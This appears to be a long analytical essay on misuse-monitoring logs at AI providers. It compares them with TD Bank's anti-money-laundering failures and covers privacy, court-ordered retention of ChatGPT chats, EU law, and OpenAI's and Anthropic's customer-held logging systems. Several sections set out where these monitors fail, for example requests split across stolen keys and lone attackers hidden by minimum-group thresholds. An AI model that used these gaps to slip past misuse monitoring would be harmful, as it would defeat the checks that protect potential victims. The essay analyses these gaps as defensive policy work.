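Keeping records for a long time also cannot supply details that nobody recorded. TD filed 564 cash reports, covering about $413 million, that named the account holders but not David, who had brought in the money, so a search of those reports for his name would find nothing. In June 2023, the bank's data also wrongly listed the United States as the destination of about 7% of its outgoing international wires, an error that may have gone back ten years. A re-scan for transfers to high-risk countries would miss those wires until somebody corrected the destinations. An AI provider faces the same problem if it keeps prompts but not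 the model's answers, or loses the link between an API key and the person using it.

According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, FinCEN found that TD had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, which is less than 0.01% of the value that went unmonitored. The lookback will probably find more, but even if the total were ten times as large, more than 99.9% of the unmonitored value would not be suspicious.

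### How well the comparison holds

Banks have to know more about their customers than most AI providers do. They must identify the people behind a company that opens an account, and they can compare its transactions with the business it claims to run. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. An AI provider could likewise monitor long-standing business accounts less closely than new ones.

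Identity checks are weaker in practice than on paper, though. At TD, criminals used shell companies and other people's names, and one group obtained debit cards with photocopied passports. Bribed employees opened accounts for people who were not present. Thousands of fraudulent accounts and stolen API keys defeat AI providers' identity checks in a similar way.

The law also requires banks to look for suspicious activity and report it, and regulators inspect how they do so. AI providers' clearest reporting duty covers only child sexual abuse material. But legal duties did not prevent the failures at TD. Regulators fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a different Ponzi scheme, and they criticised its monitoring again in 2015 and 2018. TD still expected its anti-money-laundering budget to stay flat from year to year.

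Banks and AI providers also have different incentives. A bank that misses laundering risks a large penalty, while an unnecessary report takes little more than staff time, so the bank has a reason to report too much. The House committee complained of an emphasis on "low-value reporting", and Anthony criticised the whole system as intrusive and lacking oversight. An AI provider is more likely to hear from customers whose harmless requests it blocked than from victims of misuse it missed, so without outside pressure it may monitor too little. Even in banking, the right amount of pressure is unclear. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether FinCEN's proposed reform would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

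Transaction data also differ from AI prompts. A bank's rules can add up amounts and compare dates exactly, but the bank can infer little about why someone deposited $9,000. Users often reveal their purpose in a prompt, which may make misuse easier to detect, but software has to interpret language to identify that purpose.

AI providers may have their greatest advantage over banks in the cost of reviewing alerts. U.S. Bank limited its alerts because people had to read them, and TD estimated that it would need almost three times its anti-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new system. An AI provider can have a language model read the alerts first and pass only the most serious to people. This screening would not prevent a failure like TD's, where managers left the cash rules off for more than ten years, or like Anthropic's, where contractors' traffic went without biological-weapons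 filters for eleven months.

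## What does keeping everything cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

In the break-even rule for blanket logging, c is the full cost of keeping one request. Storage makes up very little of that cost, and much of the rest is the risk to the people who wrote the prompts. Thieves can steal a stored conversation, employees can browse it, police and courts can demand it, and the company can later use it for another purpose. People who know about the log may also stop asking certain questions.

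### Theft and snooping

AI companies have already let stored chats leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million log entries, some of which included users' chats. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. That leak came from the chat history shown to users, so a smaller monitoring log would not have prevented it.

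According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned during a copyright case that keeping logs for longer would create new risks of a breach. OpenAI was trying to limit its obligations in that case, but the basic point is hard to dispute because deleted logs can't be stolen.

Some of the clearest evidence of insider abuse comes from other industries. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms before a colleague noticed. Ring settled for $5.8 million.

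In a related complaint, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven. It concerns reviewers who have the company's permission, so access controls that stop a rogue employee would not address it. In a different privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

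### Other uses and self-censorship

Companies sometimes collect data for security and then use it for something else. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then used that information to target advertising. It paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. A company that keeps a misuse log faces the same temptation, because a month of real conversations is valuable for training models or studying customers.

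Evidence that surveillance makes people censor themselves is indirect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly a quarter soon after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. In a 2008 survey by the German polling institute Forsa, about half of respondents said they would avoid phoning or emailing a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor because the law now required telecom companies to store connection records. Opponents of the law had commissioned the survey, and respondents may not have acted as they said they would.

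Both examples involve the state, and people may worry less about a company's 30-day log. But people also tell chatbots things they would never look up on Wikipedia.

### Police and courts

*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. It also quotes experts who warn that these histories reveal a person's thoughts and intentions with unusual clarity. Police can often get a history from the suspect's own phone or account, so the count does not show how often a case depended on a provider's monitoring log.

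A provider's records can also be used as evidence against it. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The previous June, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter for violent content, but a second account stayed active. Victims' families and the provincial government sued the company for negligence. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the chat logs to stay sealed and a US judge refused. Selective logging might not have avoided this, since OpenAI had already identified the first account. Cases like this give providers a reason, largely unrelated to users' privacy, to keep fewer records.

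### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often the model reproduced their articles. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so.

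In *Order*, issued on 13 May 2025, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve from then on all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that this threatened the privacy of its "hundreds of millions of users". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright.

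The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. Consumers were the most exposed because they could not negotiate such an exemption.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) summarises the agreement that ended it, which Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already set aside. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but required OpenAI to continue preserving data from accounts linked to listed internet domains.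 The court had thus moved from something like blanket logging to something more selective.

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it still held user data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The data probably went back to April because OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. A user who deleted a conversation in mid-April could have expected it to be erased by mid-May, but OpenAI might still have had it more than six months after the deletion.

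### What OpenAI had to hand over

The chats OpenAI later gave the newspapers' lawyers came from a different set. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes it as a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The company said the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant conversations, but the Times refused.

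Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with personal details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three things protected them: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, reasoning that would apply to nearly any prompt log.

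Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a related class action the same 20 million logs as the newspapers, according to a December filing by the company (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, she ordered it to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these as anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light.

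Removing names offers limited protection. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can easily trace much "anonymised" data back to individuals. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chats usually contain more personal detail than searches. But the lawyers in the OpenAI case faced much stricter limits on their use of the data than people who read the AOL data did.

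Heavy redaction protects users well but can make data hard to use. OpenAI's first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. If a provider redacted its monitoring log this heavily, investigators might have nothing useful to read.

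In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) made two allegations that matter for any retention promise: that OpenAI had continued to delete logs after the preservation order, and that it already held 78 million de-identified conversations in a separate dataset while telling the court that retrieving and cleaning even 20 million would be costly. They also alleged that OpenAI kept searchable logs in "30-day tables", then deleted some and compressed the rest for long-term storage. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

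Even if OpenAI is right about its own conduct, engineers at any provider may copy conversations into a research dataset with its own deletion schedule, and old logs may survive in a compressed form that is hard to search. Keeping compressed logs is a poor tradeoff because a court can still demand them but the safety team can hardly re-scan them.

Other companies face similar demands. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. Even if a company promises to delete conversations after 30 days, someone with legal authority can require it to keep them.

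### Data minimisation and storage limitation

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger says of chatbot companies, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". He is describing data minimisation, a principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies to AI providers that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

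Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and to limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes (data minimisation). The company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no general time limit, so the company has to justify the retention period it chooses.

A provider also needs a legal basis for the log. For misuse monitoring, the most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to show that it has a legitimate aim, that the processing is necessary for that aim, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. Preventing cyberattacks easily counts as a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show. In the earlier example of separate thresholds for logging and blocking, a provider could preserve 97% of harmful requests by storing 1% of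 harmless traffic. A regulator could reasonably ask why the provider needed to store the other 99%. The provider's best answer would be that some campaigns consist of ordinary-looking requests, which a lower threshold does not catch.

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A blanket log of conversations is certain to contain some of this information, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to process it.

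The EU Court of Justice has applied these principles to private companies. In 2022, it ruled that Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, could not keep a test copy of customer data for longer than it needed to run the tests and fix a fault. Digi had left the copy in place after the repair, and a hacker later got into the database and warned the company. In 2024, in a case against Meta, the Court ruled that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Neither case involved security monitoring, but both suggest that the Court would not accept possible future usefulness as a reason to keep prompts.

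A user's right to have data erased has exceptions. One covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could have relied on another exception, for legal claims, to keep European chats in 2025, but it probably would not have justified keeping every European user's deleted chats.

### The EU rulings on telecom data

The Court has considered blanket retention most thoroughly in cases about telephone and internet records. In 2006, after terrorist attacks in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive requiring telecom companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

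In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck the directive down. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no conceivable link to crime. The directive also set no objective limits on which officials could see the data or for what offences, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. The Court thought such storage could give people "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance".

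Several countries kept similar laws of their own. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that EU law does not allow member states to require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime. It did allow targeted retention, which limits storage to people, places or periods that objective evidence connects with serious crime. For example, a state might require companies to keep records from around an airport.

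The 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* sets out the main exceptions. A state may order general retention when it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. The Court also accepted the "quick freeze", in which the authorities order companies to keep data they still have past its normal deletion date. In a 2022 ruling on an Irish murder case, the Court explained that a freeze can cover data about people who are not suspects, such as the victim and the victim's contacts.

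The 2020 judgment also covered a French law that required telecom companies to analyse all users' connection data for patterns linked to terrorism. The Court treated this automatic analysis as an interference with privacy in itself, even if nobody read the data afterwards. It allowed such analysis only when there was a serious threat to national security. It also required a person to re-examine any positive result before the authorities acted against someone, because automatic analysis always has some margin of error.

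The Court rejected blanket retention even when storage periods were shorter. In *SpaceNet* (2022), a German law required companies to store location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The Court found the law incompatible with EU rules because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's life.

The Court was more flexible in April 2024, in its second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which concerned a French agency that pursued online piracy. It allowed general retention of IP addresses even for investigating ordinary offences, as long as companies store them separately from other data so that nobody can combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

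### What the rulings mean for AI providers

These telecom rulings bind states that order companies to retain data, so they are useful to AI providers only as an analogy. They do not prohibit a provider from deciding to keep its own logs. In the EU, the GDPR mainly governs that decision.

| Type of telecom retention | When the Court allows it | Closest equivalent at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Serious threat to national security, for a limited time | Blanket logging, but without the content |
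| Data on certain people or places | Serious crime, using objective criteria | Fuller logging for higher-risk accounts or models |
| Quick preservation of existing data | Serious crime, by an order that a court can review | Saving an account's recent history after a flag |
| Everyone's internet addresses | Serious crime; other offences if stored separately | Keeping account metadata apart from prompts |

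Quick preservation has the same weakness as fuller logging after a first flag, because it cannot recover what the company has already deleted.

The analogy understates the problem in one respect, because storing prompts and answers means storing content. In 2014, the Court said that the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, because companies were not storing the content of communications.

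The comparison overstates the problem in other respects. The directive applied to every telecom company, so telephone users could not avoid it, and it was meant to supply data to the authorities. AI users can choose between providers, at least in principle, and a provider mainly uses its log to protect its own service and other people. Those differences would shrink if every leading provider kept everything, or if a government required them to. A European law that forced AI providers to store all prompts would probably face a challenge based on these rulings.

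### Duties to keep records

Some laws require AI companies to keep logs. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must be able to record events automatically. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most such systems.

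The Act's logging duty applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not automatically one. The event log also does not have to contain every prompt in full. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires selective logging of input data, in which the log must include the input for which the search found a match.

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, they must preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days. They do not have to search for such material, so they can meet these duties without keeping a blanket log.

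Under the Stored Communications Act, American authorities can also ask a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court order. OpenAI cited the Act in the Tumbler Ridge case when it tried to keep the shooter's logs sealed. If the Act covers chatbots, as OpenAI's argument implies, the police can have records preserved quickly without requiring providers to store everything in advance.

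### How much safeguards help

Supporters of blanket logging argue that a short window and strict controls remove most of the harm. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of staff access and offers eligible organisations their own encryption keys. Safeguards like these should make cases like Ring's less likely, because employees who know their access is recorded have more reason not to abuse it, although an access log only helps if somebody checks it.

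A shorter window reduces how much a single theft can reveal. In the running example, a 30-day log contains 3 billion requests, compared with 36.5 billion in a one-year log. But the number of people affected doesn't fall by nearly as much, because even someone who uses the service once a week always has about four conversations in the 30-day log. An intruder who goes unnoticed can also copy each day's traffic before the provider deletes it. Intrusions in the Brickstorm campaign lasted 393 days on average, and in that time a thief could collect about 14 months of conversations from a 30-day log.

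Neither kind of safeguard offers much protection against court orders. An access log would record that lawyers had received the conversations but wouldn't prevent it. A 30-day window would limit an order to recent traffic, but only until the order stopped the deletion. Separate storage and customer-held encryption keys may make disclosure harder, but a court can usually compel a provider to produce any text it can still read.

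### Innocent people in a selective log

Selective logging protects most users' privacy by discarding their prompts, but nearly everything it keeps is harmless too. In the running example, false alarms outnumber real misuse by about 11,000 to one.

Providers also tend to keep flagged content for longer. If the provider in the example kept it for two years, as Anthropic may, 100,000 false alarms a day would add up to 73 million harmless requests. That is about one fortieth of the 3 billion in the 30-day blanket log, which puts far fewer people's words at risk at any one time. But each of those people faces a greater risk, because their words stay in the log 24 times as long, staff are more likely to read them, and a thief or a prosecutor would find them already marked as suspicious.

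False alarms cluster in certain professions, so selective logging also burdens some users more than others, whereas blanket logging affects everyone equally until somebody searches the log. A provider can reduce this harm by checking flags promptly and deleting the false ones, which the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate also supports. A second model could do much of that checking within hours, so there is little reason to keep an obvious false alarm for two years.

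## Can all traffic be analysed without the provider reading it?

Theft, snooping and court orders are most harmful when the provider holds text that people can read. Two systems came out of the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule: OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both are meant to let software search business customers' conversations without the provider's staff reading them.

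Both systems still need a log. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide for developers. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR):

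1. Automated classifiers check the request and the answer, as they do for every ZDR customer.
2. The system selects the exchange for storage if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy picks it.
3. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes the record to the customer's own storage, on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy.
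5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
6. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete it earlier.

Customers can also manage their own encryption keys, the secret values that turn a record back into readable text. OpenAI then can't unlock a record with its own key alone. In such systems, the monitoring software usually has to send a request to the customer's key service each time it unlocks a record, so the customer can see the request and cut off access.

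Step 2 makes PSP a form of selective logging with a sample added, which fits awkwardly with its purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. If each request looks ordinary, a classifier may not refer any of them.

The table shows the average number of requests the system would store from a campaign of 20. The referral and sampling rates are invented because OpenAI's data-control documentation doesn't include them.

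| Share of the campaign that the classifier refers | With a 1% sample of the rest | With a 10% sample of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 16.4 |

The sample adds little if the classifier refers most of the campaign. If the classifier refers none of it, a 10% sample has about a 61% chance of including at least two of the 20 requests, and a 1% sample has less than a 2% chance. PSP's value against slow campaigns therefore depends mainly on how readily the classifier refers requests. A classifier that referred everything about network security would preserve most of a cyber campaign, but also a great deal of honest work.

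OpenAI might also get some information from requests it doesn't store. Its zero data retention (ZDR) terms exclude customer content from the abuse logs but don't clearly exclude metadata derived from that content, such as classifier scores. If OpenAI keeps those scores, it can add them up across requests, though such totals have weaknesses.

Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", is a second version of PSP that keeps the records on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI can impose it in place of ZDR. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys to content stored this way. Its data-control documentation describes the logs only as encrypted and refers readers to a technical white paper.

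### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has published less about how its system works. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, which new requests enter as old ones expire. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. When they find a pattern, they send a flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

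The window presumably includes every request. Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly, but the retention rule that EFS adapts covers all traffic, and Anthropic argues that effective detection requires correlating stored data across time and accounts. If so, EFS is blanket logging with a different owner, and its log could contain a campaign that no classifier had detected. Anthropic could also re-scan the window with a newer classifier, whereas under PSP, OpenAI could re-scan only the traffic that the old classifier had selected or that was in the sample.

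Sources differ slightly on how long the customer must keep the log. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the 30-day requirement remains. Customers can probably keep the log for longer than 30 days but not for less.

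Customers choose which of EFS's three parts to turn on: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review. Anthropic says EFS requires no human review by its employees, which is weaker than promising that they will never look. It is also unclear what happens if a customer turns on the storage but not the automated review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working with Anthropic on questions including when a person is "ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify when this is allowed.

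Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing, reading and writing the data, and for egress (data leaving its cloud). The egress charge suggests that at least some of the analysis happens outside that cloud. Suppose a company sends a million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each. Its 30-day log is 300 gigabytes, which costs $6 a month to store at two cents a gigabyte. If the monitor read the whole log from outside the cloud every day, egress at nine cents a gigabyte would cost $810 a month. Reading each request only once would cost $27 a month. These are small sums for a bank, but they give Anthropic a reason to condense the log instead of rereading it.

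### Who can use them

PSP is still rolling out to API customers in phases, and EFS is in public beta. Each company decides who is eligible. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where businesses request access, states that submitting the form does not guarantee access.

Neither system covers consumers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models.

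### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, the pattern-finding tool that also exposed gaps in its safety classifiers, protects privacy differently. The provider holds the conversations, but analysts normally see only descriptions of large groups of them. As Anthropic described it in 2024, Clio works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details.
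2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A model names and describes each group, again with instructions to omit private information.
4. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, checks the remaining descriptions for private details and arranges them by theme.

To test accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic had a model grade how much private information remained after each stage. The amount fell step by step, and the final descriptions contained practically none.

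Clio can reveal coordination that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search rankings, though the individual conversations did not look like violations.

However, the accuracy test provides little information about rare misuse. If the provider in the running example handles 5 million conversations a day, an error rate of 6% would misplace 300,000 of them, and nobody studying broad topics would notice if one concerned a weapon. A more basic problem is that the minimum group size, which protects individuals by preventing a lone user's unusual conversation from appearing as its own group, also hides a lone attacker. Anthropic can relax that protection in safety investigations, where a few authorised staff can trace a group back to accounts, but the privacy results then no longer apply in full.

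### The three approaches compared

"Not stated" means that the companies' announcements and OpenAI's data-control documentation don't give the answer.

| | PSP with ZDR | EFS | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic kept | Referred requests plus a sample; rates not stated | Apparently everything in the window | Nothing extra; it uses conversations Anthropic already has |
| Period | 30 days | Apparently at least 30 days | Depends on the ordinary retention rules |
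| Custody | Customer | Customer, if it opts in | Anthropic |
| Keys | Customer can manage its own | Customer can manage its own | Anthropic |
| What the provider's staff see | Category and severity of alerts | Not stated; flags go to the customer | Descriptions of groups |
| Who reviews the content | Customer; OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer; Anthropic review not required | Anthropic, in investigations |
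| Patterns linked across customers | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, across the accounts in the sample |
| Method and criteria for flags | Broad categories only | Broad categories only | Published method |
| Availability | Phased rollout to eligible API customers | Public beta for eligible businesses | Internal tool |

In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has gone further than the approach Gogia attributed to OpenAI, because the customer holds the case and also receives the alert.

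### When the customer is the misuser

EFS relies on the customer to act on a flag. A large bank has good reason to, and companies already watch for insiders who abuse their systems. If an employee uses the model to plan a theft, the bank's security team can compare the flag with the employee's job, other activity and access rights, none of which Anthropic can see.

The arrangement fails if the person who receives the flags is the one misusing the model. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request had set it up to send biology questions to more permissive models, so a flag sent to that operator would have warned the wrong person. The problem is milder with companies that build products on Claude. The coding company Cognition welcomed EFS because its customers' data and identities "never leave our side", so if one of its users used Claude to commit a crime, Anthropic would depend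 on Cognition to identify them.

Anthropic relies mainly on vetting its customers, confirming each organisation's eligibility before granting access. Its real-time classifiers also run on all traffic, wherever the log is stored, and one of them blocked the chikungunya request. Vetting is weaker against a company that changes after approval or has a few bad employees in its security team. Anthropic hasn't said whether it also receives a copy of each flag, or what it does when a customer ignores one.

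OpenAI handles dishonest customers better because it receives each alert's category and severity itself and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can't hide the alert from OpenAI. It could withdraw the key or delete the records, but OpenAI would still have its index and could notice that the records no longer opened.

### When somebody has stolen the account

Customer-held storage should work much better against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim, wants to know about the intrusion and has the evidence to recognise it. The provider may see only that requests made with a company's key are now about network flaws, but the company knows that the key belongs to a program that sorts invoices.

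But an intruder who can steal an API key may also be able to reach the cloud account that holds the log. Encryption would stop them reading the log if they didn't have the decryption keys, but it wouldn't stop them deleting it. OpenAI's index would at least show that records had existed. A careful customer would keep the log in a separate cloud account, with different administrators from the systems that use the model.

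Speed is another difficulty. Somebody at the customer has to read the flag before the intruder finishes, and an intrusion can take as little as a few hours. A global bank has analysts on duty all night, but a manufacturer with 200 employees probably doesn't. A provider that could see the content might respond sooner than the manufacturer would.

### Checking a flag without the content

A provider that sees only "cybersecurity, high severity" can't tell an attack from a security test. Suppose OpenAI has 10,000 customers on PSP, ten of which are misusing the model. A certain pattern of alerts appears for nine of those ten and for 5% of the innocent ones, mostly security companies:

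| | Misusing | Innocent | Share misusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with the alert pattern | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Of these, customers that refuse to share records | 8 | about 100 | 7% |

If OpenAI suspended every customer with the pattern, it would cut off more than 50 innocent companies for each guilty one. OpenAI has said publicly that customers can investigate in their own systems and choose to share relevant content if they want to appeal. The second row assumes that four in five innocent customers share content and that all but one of the guilty customers refuse. Even then, a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because a law firm or hospital may have no right to share the text.

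A customer may share only some of its records. If it decrypts the original record, OpenAI could normally detect any alteration, but if it sends a copy from its own systems, OpenAI has no easy way to know whether the copy is complete.

OpenAI could also move a customer it suspects of misuse to Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content, but it must first notify the customer in writing. Honest customers deserve that notice, though it also gives anyone misusing the service a chance to stop or switch providers.

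Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by leaving the judgement to the customer, who then has to sort out the false alarms. At the running example's false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company with a million requests a day would get 1,000 false flags a day, which would take about 17 hours to read at a minute each. Flags based on patterns should be much rarer than flags on single requests, but neither announcement gives a rate. Banks with too few investigators capped their alerts or left them unread, and Anthropic's customers might do the same. Gogia similarly said of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

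The provider also loses a way to improve its classifier. Reviewers who can read a wrongly flagged conversation learn why the classifier was wrong and can add the conversation to its training data. If customers only report that a flag was false, the provider learns how often the classifier errs but not why. OpenAI will see such examples only from customers who volunteer them, and those customers may not be representative.

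### Campaigns that cross customers

Suppose an intruder steals keys from 20 companies and uses each key to send one request. If each company holds its own log, every log contains only one harmless-looking request from the intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic describe detecting misuse across accounts, but neither says whether this means accounts at different customers or only those within one organisation.

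A provider could still link some accounts by comparing network addresses, payment details and the timing of requests. Anthropic relied heavily on that kind of evidence in its distillation cases. Detection would suffer most for campaigns in which only the text links the accounts, such as when many accounts send the same unusual instruction.

The monitoring software could send an embedding of each request to a central system, which would look for similar embeddings from other customers. The provider would then hold data derived from every conversation, and an embedding precise enough to link two requests also reveals something about their subject. Clio's grouping could be a compromise if each customer's monitoring software exported only short summaries, but a rule that dropped small groups would also drop a campaign of 20 requests.

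This gap probably matters less among vetted businesses than among consumers, because anyone who can open thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to go through an eligibility check. Stolen keys are the main exception. Vetting doesn't help much against them, because keys are stolen from well-protected companies too.

### Courts

Neither system would have protected the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to produce in the copyright case, because they came from consumers. Holding their own logs should give business customers some protection, since a court can more easily order a company to hand over data on its own servers than locked data on someone else's. OpenAI said the order to preserve chats did not affect its ZDR customers because it never had their data.

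A log held by the customer still exists, though, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach such a log. In American civil cases, a party may have to produce documents it controls but doesn't possess. A provider whose software can read the log every day might struggle to argue that it doesn't control it. Customer-managed keys would strengthen the provider's case, because the customer could refuse to unlock the log.

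Customers also become more exposed in lawsuits. A company that used to have real ZDR had no prompts from this source for its opponents to demand. It now holds at least some of its employees' exchanges for 30 days, and anyone suing it can ask for them. Convective therefore advises companies to apply their own access controls and retention policies to these records.

### Verifying what the software reads

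Customers can check where a log is stored and who holds its keys, but it is harder for them to check what the software does with the text after decrypting it. The DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. The provider's own software has to read the text to scan it.

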